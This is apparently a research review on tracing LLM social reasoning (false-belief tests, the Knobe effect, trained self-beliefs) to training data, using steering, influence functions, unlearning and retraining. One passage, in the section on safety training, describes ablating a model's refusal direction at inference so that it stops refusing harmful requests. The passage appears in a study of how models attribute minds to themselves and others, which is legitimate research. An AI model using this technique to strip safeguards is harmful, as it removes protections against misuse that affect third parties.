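Steering worked best at layers 10 to 12. When the sentence did not contain "thinks", adding the vector raised accuracy for characters who had missed the move and lowered it for characters who had seen it, as the word itself does. Subtracting the vector had the opposite effects. The one exception was that when the sentence already contained "thinks" and the character had missed the move, both adding and subtracting the vector reduced accuracy. The team suggests that adding it on top of the word may simply have disrupted the model.

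The experiment shows that something in the activations that distinguishes the two kinds of sentence also affects the answer. Whether this is the meaning of "thinks" is less clear, because "Ed thinks the keys are in the" also differs from "Ed goes to get the keys from the" in its preposition and in describing a state instead of an action. A vector built from "Ed says the keys are in the" or "Ed knows the keys are in the" would help distinguish these possibilities. The team tested only one mental verb and recommends extending the analysis to others, such as "believe" and "assume".

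### Training a model on reactions to everyday events

Adding training is the reverse of unlearning. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used ten instruction-tuned models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. They based the experiment on Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy. It holds that a belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable", shapes how a person reacts to events, copes with them, remembers them and explains them.

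The team chose six such beliefs in three opposing pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. GPT-4o wrote about 343 short reactions expressing each belief, using the same everyday situations for all six. For example, someone who feels incapable might think, "I can't even manage this," after missing a bus. Words that named the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the reactions. The team then trained a separate low-rank adapter on each belief's reactions.

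The test used 96 new situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. Some questions asked for the kind of immediate reaction found in the training data. Others asked about things the training data did not cover, such as what the speaker would do next or why the event had happened. On this second kind of question, the models chose the reply that matched their training 31% to 41% of the time, up from 17% before the added training.

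The simplest explanation would be that the models had learned certain phrases and recognised them in the test. The team checked this in several ways:

- No test reply appeared word for word in the training data, and only 1.7% shared a run of five words with it.
- Replies that resembled the training data more did shift more, by 39 points in the most similar third. But the least similar third still shifted by 15 points.
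- Removing the test questions closest to the training data changed the results by no more than 2.2 points in the six models checked.
- Training on emotionally neutral replies to the same situations did not produce the same shifts, although it did make the models choose "worthy" replies more often.

A general shift towards negative or positive replies explains only part of the effect. When a model chose a reply with the same tone as its training, it chose the specific belief it was trained on about half the time, compared with a third by chance. "Unlovable" was an exception, because training on it increased "worthless" replies more than "unlovable" ones.

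"Belief" here means a belief that a model expresses in the first person, not one that it attributes to someone else. No reply is correct in the way that "the hall" is the correct answer about Ed. A model could come to describe itself as incapable without getting better or worse at working out what Ed knows.

Even so, the training affected answers about other people. Wu and colleagues rewrote the test to ask about Sam, whose thoughts appeared in one version of the training data, and Jordan, who appeared in none. Answers about the model itself, Sam and Jordan shifted by similar amounts. On SocialIQA questions rewritten in the first person, models trained on a negative belief scored 4 to 18 points lower than those trained on its positive counterpart, for all three pairs of beliefs. The lower-scoring models may have been answering in character rather than losing social reasoning. For example,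 a model trained to call itself worthless may choose "ashamed" when asked how "you" would feel after winning at arm wrestling.

As a further check, the team measured how much more likely training had made each reply to the bare prompt "Say something", and subtracted this from the reply's score. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift then fell from about 22 points to 6 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. This suggests that the model had mostly become more likely to say that kind of sentence in any context. It had not clearly learned to interpret situations in light of a belief, as people do in Beck's theory.

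This experiment also points to a weakness in sorting a corpus by topic and format. All six sets of reactions describe the same events in the same style, so WebOrganizer would probably put them in the same bin. But they push a model's answers in different directions, so much of their influence could cancel out when averaged over the bin.

### The Knobe effect

For moral intentions, the most direct evidence about later training concerns a bias named after the philosopher Joshua Knobe. In the standard example, a company's chairman learns that a new programme will raise profits but harm the environment. The chairman says that only the profits matter and goes ahead, and the environment is harmed. Most people say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. If the programme helps the environment instead and nothing else changes, most people say that the chairman did not help it intentionally.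 The chairman's attitude to the side effect is the same in both stories, so people's judgement of the intention seems to depend on whether the outcome is morally good or bad.

*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) looked for this effect in base models and their fine-tuned versions, using 80 short scenarios, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing it will kill babies and not caring. The models rated from 0 to 10 how intentional the side effect was. The table shows the average rating for harmful effects minus the average for helpful ones.

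| Model | Base | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.05 | 1.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.09 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

For comparison, the gap was 3.15 in an earlier study in which 22 people rated 20 of these scenarios. Every fine-tuned model has a clear gap, and no base model has a gap of more than about half a point.

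The base models may just have been bad at the task, so these results don't show that fine-tuning taught the models this bias. The base models' average ratings were between 3.5 and 5.6 for both harmful and helpful effects, even though the harmful cases include Bill's gadget. We would see roughly the same ratings if a base model often wrote a plausible number with little regard to the story. Raimondi and colleagues think that pretraining text probably contains the human bias, and that fine-tuning amplified a bias the models already had. To test whether the bias was there before fine-tuning, one could show the base models a few worked examples, or compare the probabilities they give to "intentionally" and "unintentionally".

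To locate the bias in the network, the team compared the models' activations for harmful and helpful scenarios. In the fine-tuned versions, the differences were concentrated in the middle and later layers. The team then ran each scenario through both the base and fine-tuned versions of a model and replaced the fine-tuned version's activations at one layer with those from the base version. At the most effective layer, this reduced the gap to 0.00 in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and to 0.03 in Gemma 2 9B. Scores on four general tests fell by only about one point on average.

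The team describes this as tracing the bias to a small set of layers, but replacing the activations at layer 15 also replaces the results of all the layers before it. The network is then a base model up to that point and a fine-tuned model afterwards. The result therefore shows that the later fine-tuned layers don't produce the bias when given the base model's activations, but it doesn't show that layer 15 contains the bias.

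### Instruction, reasoning and safety training

Different stages of fine-tuning can have different effects. On the stories about Ed and his keys, instruction tuning made models somewhat better at the harder false-belief version, in which Ed did not see the keys being moved and the sentence did not say "thinks". Rivière and colleagues saw the same improvement in OLMo 2 13B. In the wider comparison by Kouwenhoven and colleagues, training for reasoning had the opposite effect and made models depend even more on the verb. But the test only measured the probability of the next words, so the reasoning models could not reason before answering.

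Safety training may affect a different kind of judgement, about whether something has a mind at all. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, studied three small instruction-tuned models from the Llama and Gemma families. They found the direction in the activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and removed it while the model was running. The model then stops refusing harmful requests, which approximates a model without safety training and requires no retraining.

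The team published newer figures in July in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values*. When the researchers removed the direction, the models' average rating of their own minds rose from 2.2 to 4.8 on a scale from 0 to 10. Ratings for technology such as robots rose from 1.9 to 3.7, and for animals from 4.0 to 5.6, closer to the human average of 6.3. Ratings for humans rose only from 7.0 to 7.6, which was not statistically significant.

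Scores on theory-of-mind tests hardly changed. In the July results, accuracy fell by 1.4 points on one test and rose by 0.2 on another, and neither change was significant. In the March results, however, accuracy on the second test fell by 4.2 points, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.063). A small effect is still possible, but not one comparable to the change in the ratings of minds.

How readily a model says that a robot has a mind can change a lot without much change in how well the model works out what a person knows. This separation may not hold for every model. Kim and colleagues report that at the start of their project, suppressing claims of consciousness reduced theory-of-mind scores in all the models they were studying, and that this changed with later releases. They regard the separation as an engineering achievement.

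### Timing, training stage and source documents

Matlin and colleagues scored only pretraining documents, so their influence map cannot show these later effects. If fine-tuning strengthened a judgement about intentions, high-scoring pretraining text might still have contributed by teaching the model something that fine-tuning built on.

Checkpoints can show when a change occurred, but not which text caused it. OLMo 2 7B trained on about 4 trillion tokens, so 50 evenly spaced checkpoints are about 80 billion tokens apart. Even if researchers listed every document between two checkpoints, most would resemble documents already used in training. The model may have become better able to learn from such text. If it learned the association from ordinary uses of "thinks" throughout the corpus, there may be no particular set of documents to find. That would also fit the finding that unlearning text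 about social life had no detectable effect on answers to false-belief questions.

Added training gives stronger evidence of cause than checkpoints do, because the researchers choose the text and can compare the result with a control. But it shows how a few hundred examples can change a finished model, which doesn't establish how the model originally learned its judgements. A model might learn to call itself incapable from 343 replies even if its ordinary judgements about people came from millions of unrelated pages.

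Researchers could combine the designs by computing influence scores at the checkpoints just before and after a rise in false-belief accuracy. The scores would show which kinds of text were helping at that point, and might reveal sources that no longer have much influence on the finished model. For the Knobe effect, researchers could run the 80 scenarios on the version of OLMo 3 from each stage of fine-tuning to see where the gap appears. The search for the examples responsible could then start with that stage's training data, which is much smaller than the pretraining corpus.

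## Why credit rarely belongs to single training examples

A model's social reasoning may not depend on just a few training examples, although searching for the examples responsible for a judgement assumes that it does. Many documents may contain the same lesson, so that no single one matters much. Some may help only when combined with others, or only at one stage of training. The scores used to identify influential documents may also be wrong. Researchers have tested all of these possibilities, but mostly with grammar, facts and arithmetic rather than judgements about people.

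### Documents that can replace each other

Suppose only two documents in a corpus, A and B, explain that strangers in a packed elevator put up with contact. A model needs to learn this from at least one of them to answer the question about Tracy. If researchers remove either document and retrain, the model learns the point from the other and still answers correctly. Leave-one-out retraining therefore gives neither document any credit, although a model trained without both would fail. An influence score has the same problem, because it estimates the effect of changing one document's weight while the others stay the same.

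The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, handles this case better. If documents are added to the training data one at a time, each gets credit for any improvement that follows its arrival. A document's Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible orders. Whichever of A and B arrives first gets all the credit, and each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of one half.

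The table compares this with a case where the model needs both documents, perhaps because A explains that elevators get crowded and B explains that people in crowds tolerate contact. A score of 1 means the model answers correctly.

| | Either document is enough | Both documents are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Score with only one | 1 | 0 |
| Score with both | 1 | 1 |
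| Credit for A from removing it | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of A | ½ | ½ |

Shapley values always add up to the whole effect, whereas the leave-one-out credits for A and B add up to 0 in one case and 2 in the other. But the Shapley values are the same in both cases, so a developer can't use them to tell whether deleting A is safe.

Shapley values are also impractical to calculate exactly. Thirty documents can form more than a billion different training sets, and each would require training a separate model. If a million forum threads all teach the same lesson equally well, each has a Shapley value of one millionth, which divides the credit fairly but doesn't identify a particular source.

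If either of two documents alone raises the chance of a correct answer from zero to 90%, and both together raise it to 99%, removing one lowers the chance by only 9 percentage points, while removing both lowers it by 99. The effects of removing documents one at a time can therefore add up to far less than the effect of removing them all.

Trained models show this kind of redundancy. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained a model similar to GPT-2 on English Wikipedia and tested it on facts such as which city is the capital of a country. They then trained a second model without any sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact the first model got right. For rarer names, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one half. The published figures imply that the first model got right about 660 of the 3,221 facts it had a fair chance to learn. The second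 model got 261 of these wrong, so it still got about 60% right without the sentences most likely to teach them.

The model may have correctly guessed some of the surviving facts from the sound of a name, and the filter may have missed sentences that used an unusual name. Even so, removing one of those sentences would probably have changed very little.

Training data probably repeats lessons about people even more than facts about capitals. Only some documents name the capital of Poland, but examples of people resenting being ignored appear in novels, advice columns, reviews and arguments about football.

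### Interaction and order

One document can also weaken the effect of another. In the Wikipedia experiment, the second model correctly answered some questions that the first had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to competition between answers. For example, a model trained on less text about Warsaw may be less likely to answer "Warsaw" for other countries, so it can correctly answer "Prague" for the Czech Republic. The effect of a sentence about Poland would then depend on what the training data contains about neighbouring countries.

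The effect of a document can also depend on when the model trains on it. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, using a very small network that learned the features of plants and animals. The network first learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then individual species. Early in training, the example "dog" helped it learn about sparrows, because both are animals. Once the network was learning to separate mammals from birds, the same example made it worse at predicting a sparrow's features.

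Lee and colleagues confirmed the change of sign by retraining without one example and recording the loss on the others throughout training. They also left examples out for short periods only, which changed the loss on other examples most when their estimate of influence peaked.

They then looked for similar changes in Pythia language models. At each checkpoint, they estimated the influence between two tokens by varying the parameters slightly and measuring whether the losses on both tokens rose and fell together. This method avoids inverting the Hessian. Very early in training, learning to predict opening brackets helped the model predict closing brackets, and vice versa, but the effect soon reversed. The influence between tokens in repeated sequences grew until about 30,000 training steps and then declined.

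These results concern a toy network and punctuation, and nobody has shown the same for social reasoning. But stories in which people look for objects in their actual locations might first help a model keep track of objects, then hold it back when it begins to learn about false beliefs. OLMo 2 did learn the plain facts of false-belief stories before it did well on the characters' beliefs.

A document can have different effects at different stages of training, and influence scores from a finished model would show only the last of them. Some methods instead add up a document's influence over many checkpoints, but then scores of +3 at one stage and −3 at another sum to zero. Lee and colleagues accept that such a total may accurately describe the net effect, but it would still hide the document's influence at each stage.

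### Testing the scores

Even if one document were responsible for an answer, an influence score might not identify it. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Samyadeep Basu, Phil Pope and Soheil Feizi found that the estimates were fairly accurate for small, shallow networks but often wrong for deep and wide ones. Accuracy also depended on the training settings and the choice of test example. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues considered the cause still unclear and examined how researchers check the scores. Part of the explanation, as Bae and colleagues had shown, is that influence functions and retraining measure different things.

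In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues used their pairs of models for a more direct test. They selected questions that the full model answered correctly and the filtered model did not, so the removed sentences must have made the difference. They then counted how many of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores came from the removed set. They tested four grammatical constructions as well as facts, with models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

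For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten training examples contained the same construction. The figure was at most 51% for two other constructions and at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, it was at most 35% with one corpus and 26% with Wikipedia. A simple search for matching words found the right kind of sentence every time for reflexives.

Many of the other high-scoring sentences were more loosely related to the target. For example, a sentence about a boy hurting his knee might help a model learn that a boy hurts "himself" and not "herself". Sindlinger and colleagues therefore conclude that the influential examples are relevant on average but often lack the expected property.

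Other results looked more like errors caused by the method. For Wikipedia facts, 22% of the top ten results were fragments without a finite verb, such as a place name followed by a date. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to unit normalisation, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

These figures come from a favourable scoring method, which subtracts a sentence's influence on the wrong answer from its influence on the right one. For reflexives and words such as "anymore", measuring influence on the right answer alone was not enough to find the relevant sentences. This matters for OLMo 3 because Matlin and colleagues used only the right answer. They also used TrackStar. Of the three methods in this test, TrackStar did best on facts, but K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, did best on all four grammatical constructions.

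Which documents appear to matter also depends on the attribution method. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared twelve methods based on four kinds of information: gradients, the model's internal states, similarity according to a separate embedding model, and shared words. They fine-tuned seven base models, including OLMo 3 7B, on five datasets each and used every method to score 1,000 documents per model and dataset.

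Researchers tested whether one attribution method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods used the same kind of information. When they used different kinds, it exceeded 65% only between word-based and embedding-based methods. Gradient-based and embedding-based rankings were almost uncorrelated.

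Rankings from plain gradients and from gradients adjusted by the Hessian had almost no correlation either, although one could predict the other fairly well. Schoenegger and Roth interpret this as agreement about the relative importance of documents. That interpretation seems too strong, because their test fits a separate rule for each question, and the rule can reverse the order. Predicting 75% of the pairs for a question correctly implies a rank correlation of about +0.5 or −0.5. If the average over all questions is near zero, the two rankings must be similar for some questions and roughly reversed for others.

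This study used fine-tuning data and did not measure which method was right. Even so, anyone who names a document as the source of an answer should at least check that a second method also ranks it highly.

A whole document may also be too large a unit. Coalson, Bae and colleagues found in *IF-Guide* that standard influence functions were ineffective at finding the training records that make a model toxic, so they scored individual tokens instead. Training that suppressed the harmful tokens reduced toxicity by up to ten times. Similarly, a long forum thread might contain one helpful explanation of why a friend was upset among hundreds of irrelevant posts.

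### Retraining without influential sentences

The most thorough check of influence scores so far comes from an October 2026 study of grammar. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, wanted to know how a model learns a grammatical rule from sentences that don't contain the construction being tested. Their procedure had five steps:

1. They trained five models with 67 million parameters each on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. The models differed only in their random starting values.
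2. For each of 15 constructions, they scored every training sentence by how much it supported the model's preference for correct sentences over nearly identical incorrect ones.
3. They used hand-written rules to set aside sentences that contained the construction itself. From the rest, they took the 60,000 with the highest scores, about 2.5% of the corpus.
4. They retrained each model without those sentences, keeping the same starting values and the same order of training data. For comparison, they also retrained it without 60,000 random sentences of matching length and word frequency, and without the 60,000 that shared the most words with the test.
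5. They tested all the models on sentence pairs that they had not used for scoring.

The table shows the average accuracy for five of the constructions. Guessing would score 50%.

| Construction | Full corpus | Without random sentences | Without sentences sharing words | Without influential sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "these books", not "this books" | 94.1% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| "the dogs bark", not "the dogs barks" | 92.6% | 93.1% | 93.0% | 89.9% |
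| "Tom said that Ann helped him", not "himself" | 77.4% | 77.9% | 77.3% | 61.7% |
| "Only Tom ever complains", not "Even Tom ever complains" | 81.9% | 83.9% | 82.4% | 42.0% |
| "It's herself who Ann blamed", not "It's herself who blamed Ann" | 55.4% | 50.7% | 58.7% | 6.3% |

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones for all 15 constructions in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points, with a median of about 12. Removing the influential sentences for one construction mostly affected that construction, lowering accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points and on any other by a median of 0.3.

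Shared structure explains the result better than shared words do. Where Dai and colleagues could measure it, the influential sentences matched parts of the target construction at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences. Removing the sentences with the most shared words usually had little effect.

The largest drops call for more caution. A model that had failed to learn a rule would score about 50%, but the last model in the table scored 6.3%, so it usually preferred the wrong sentence. The sentences used for scoring and testing came from the same templates, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that removal may only have shifted the model's preference between the templates' wordings. The drops for constructions that the models knew well are smaller but easier to interpret.

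This is good evidence that influence scores are useful for choosing large groups of text, but not evidence about any single sentence, because the smallest group Dai and colleagues removed contained 20,000 sentences. For the two constructions they tested at that size, removing the top 20,000 sentences did about 60% as much extra damage as removing the top 60,000. The higher-ranked sentences therefore mattered more on average, but the next 40,000 still mattered. They also note that the scores may miss redundant sentences, which have a measurable effect only when the whole group is removed.

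### Repeating the test for social reasoning

The same design would test whether a model trained without certain text is worse at judging people, which is the main question unlearning leaves open. Dai and colleagues needed about 5,700 GPU-hours to train 275 small models, but social reasoning needs larger ones. OLMo 2 7B stayed above chance on false-belief stories only after training on at least 300 billion tokens, and the 1-billion-parameter version never did.

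One training run of that size would take very roughly 9,000 GPU-hours on the same type of processor. Training five models on the original data, five with the influential text removed and five with random text removed would take about 130,000 GPU-hours. That is three or four times the 37,000 GPU-hours Matlin and colleagues report for their entire study, and it would test only one ability.

The forget sets would also have to be much larger than those Matlin and colleagues used for unlearning. Their sets contained 200 or 2,000 documents, while 2.5% of the distinct documents in Dolma 3 is about 32 million. They scored only 0.45% of the documents, so researchers would have to score far more, or train a fast classifier to recognise the kind of document that scores highly.

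Grammar has two other advantages. A program can find reflexive pronouns, but finding every story in which someone misses an important event would require a language model, which would make more errors. Linguists have also written thousands of sentence pairs that differ in only one way. The stories about Marta and the cake are paired like this too, but researchers would need hundreds of them, and the plots used for scoring would have to differ from those used for testing.

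The experiment would take less compute if it started from a late checkpoint of OLMo 3 and repeated only the rest of pretraining, once with the selected text and once without it. This would show what that text contributed late in training, but not whether the model first learned the ability from it.

### Facts and procedures

Credit seems to spread more widely for some kinds of question than for others. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared 40 factual questions with 40 mathematical ones, such as calculating the slope of a line. They used EK-FAC to score 5 million pretraining documents for two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters.

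The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. They almost never contained the answers to mathematical questions, even when those answers were elsewhere in the sample. Instead, they often showed how to solve that type of problem, with a formula or a piece of code.

A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to others, while each factual answer depended on a mostly different set of documents. Individual documents also influenced the mathematical answers less than the factual ones, relative to how much information each answer contained. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models reason by applying procedures learned from many documents rather than by retrieving stored answers.

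Social reasoning questions could resemble either kind. Knowing that guests in some countries take off their shoes is close to knowing a fact, and a model might have learned it from a few documents. Working out that Nathan will look in the basket is closer to following a procedure, because the names and objects can change while the steps stay the same. If the model does follow such a procedure, looking for the document behind its banana answer would be as unpromising as looking for the one behind 7 × 3.

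The influence map for OLMo 3 cannot show whether documents that support one false-belief question also support others, because Matlin and colleagues averaged the gradients of all the questions in a test before scoring documents. Researchers would have to score documents for each question separately and compare the results. They would also need control questions with similar wording that don't involve beliefs, to check whether shared phrasing explains any overlap.

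### Documents that recur across social tests

Matlin and colleagues did look for individual documents that support several social tests. For each additional test, they combined a document's rankings on individual questions into one score. They counted a document as recurrent if it scored at least two standard deviations above average on two or more tests. The table lists the eight documents they published.

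| Topic and format | Tests with strong support | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Adult Content × Tutorial | 6 | +35.5 |
| Crime & Law × Nonfiction Writing | 5 | +30.6 |
| Adult Content × User Review | 5 | +17.1 |
| Software × Product Page | 5 | +14.0 |
| Entertainment × About (Personal) | 5 | +11.1 |
| Games × Q&A Forum | 5 | +6.8 |
| Finance & Business × Legal Notices | 4 | +42.4 |
| Software Development × About (Personal) | 4 | +32.4 |

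None of these documents is labelled as being about social life or literature. A forum thread about games or a personal profile could easily contain useful remarks about people. It is much harder to see what a software product page or a financial legal notice would teach a model about beliefs in a negotiation, yet the product page strongly supports that test, among others.

The labels on the eight documents could be wrong, or the documents could contain something unexpected. Matlin and colleagues published the documents' identifiers without the text, but anyone can look the text up in Dolma 3. The documents may instead help with something all the tests share, such as choosing among lettered options. The published comparison includes no science test, so it can't show whether the eight documents help with science questions too. Alternatively, the documents' gradients may be unusual in a way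 that produces high scores on many tests, whatever the subject.

Recurrence alone doesn't distinguish a real source from an artefact. Random noise would rarely put the same document near the top for six tests, but a systematic error easily could. Matlin and colleagues use the list as a guide to what to inspect and do not base any claim about social reasoning on it.

### Averaging over bins

One way to handle unreliable document scores is to average them over bins. If each score is a true effect plus random noise, averaging 10,000 documents makes the noise 100 times smaller. Sindlinger and colleagues' results support this argument. In most of their comparisons, sentences with the target property scored higher on average than other sentences, even where the lists of top-scoring sentences were poor.

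Averaging does not remove an error that the documents share. Suppose the true effect of each document in a bin is 0.01, the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1, and some feature of the bin wrongly adds 0.05 to every score. With 10,000 documents, the average will be about 0.06, give or take 0.01. Five sixths of this seemingly clear result is error, and a larger sample would only make it look more certain.

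Document length could cause such an error, because unit normalisation may exaggerate the influence of short texts and push their scores further from zero in either direction. This could make the customer support bins for Literature and History, which have extreme and opposite scores, look more important than they are. Comparing short and long documents within each bin would test this.

A bin can also score highly for reasons other than its topic or format. Suppose a model is helped only by text in which people explain someone else's actions, and such text makes up 10% of one bin and 2% of another. The first bin would score about five times as high, even though neither its topic nor its format matters. A developer who added more documents from that bin would get nine irrelevant ones for every useful one. Dai and colleagues avoided this problem by grouping sentences by score and then looking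 for common features.

Bins can be redundant with each other, just as documents can. Researchers could test for this by unlearning two topics together. If the damage exceeds the sum of the damage from unlearning each one separately, the two topics can probably substitute for each other. The 24 topics form 276 pairs, so it would make sense to start with a few likely ones, such as Social Life and Literature.
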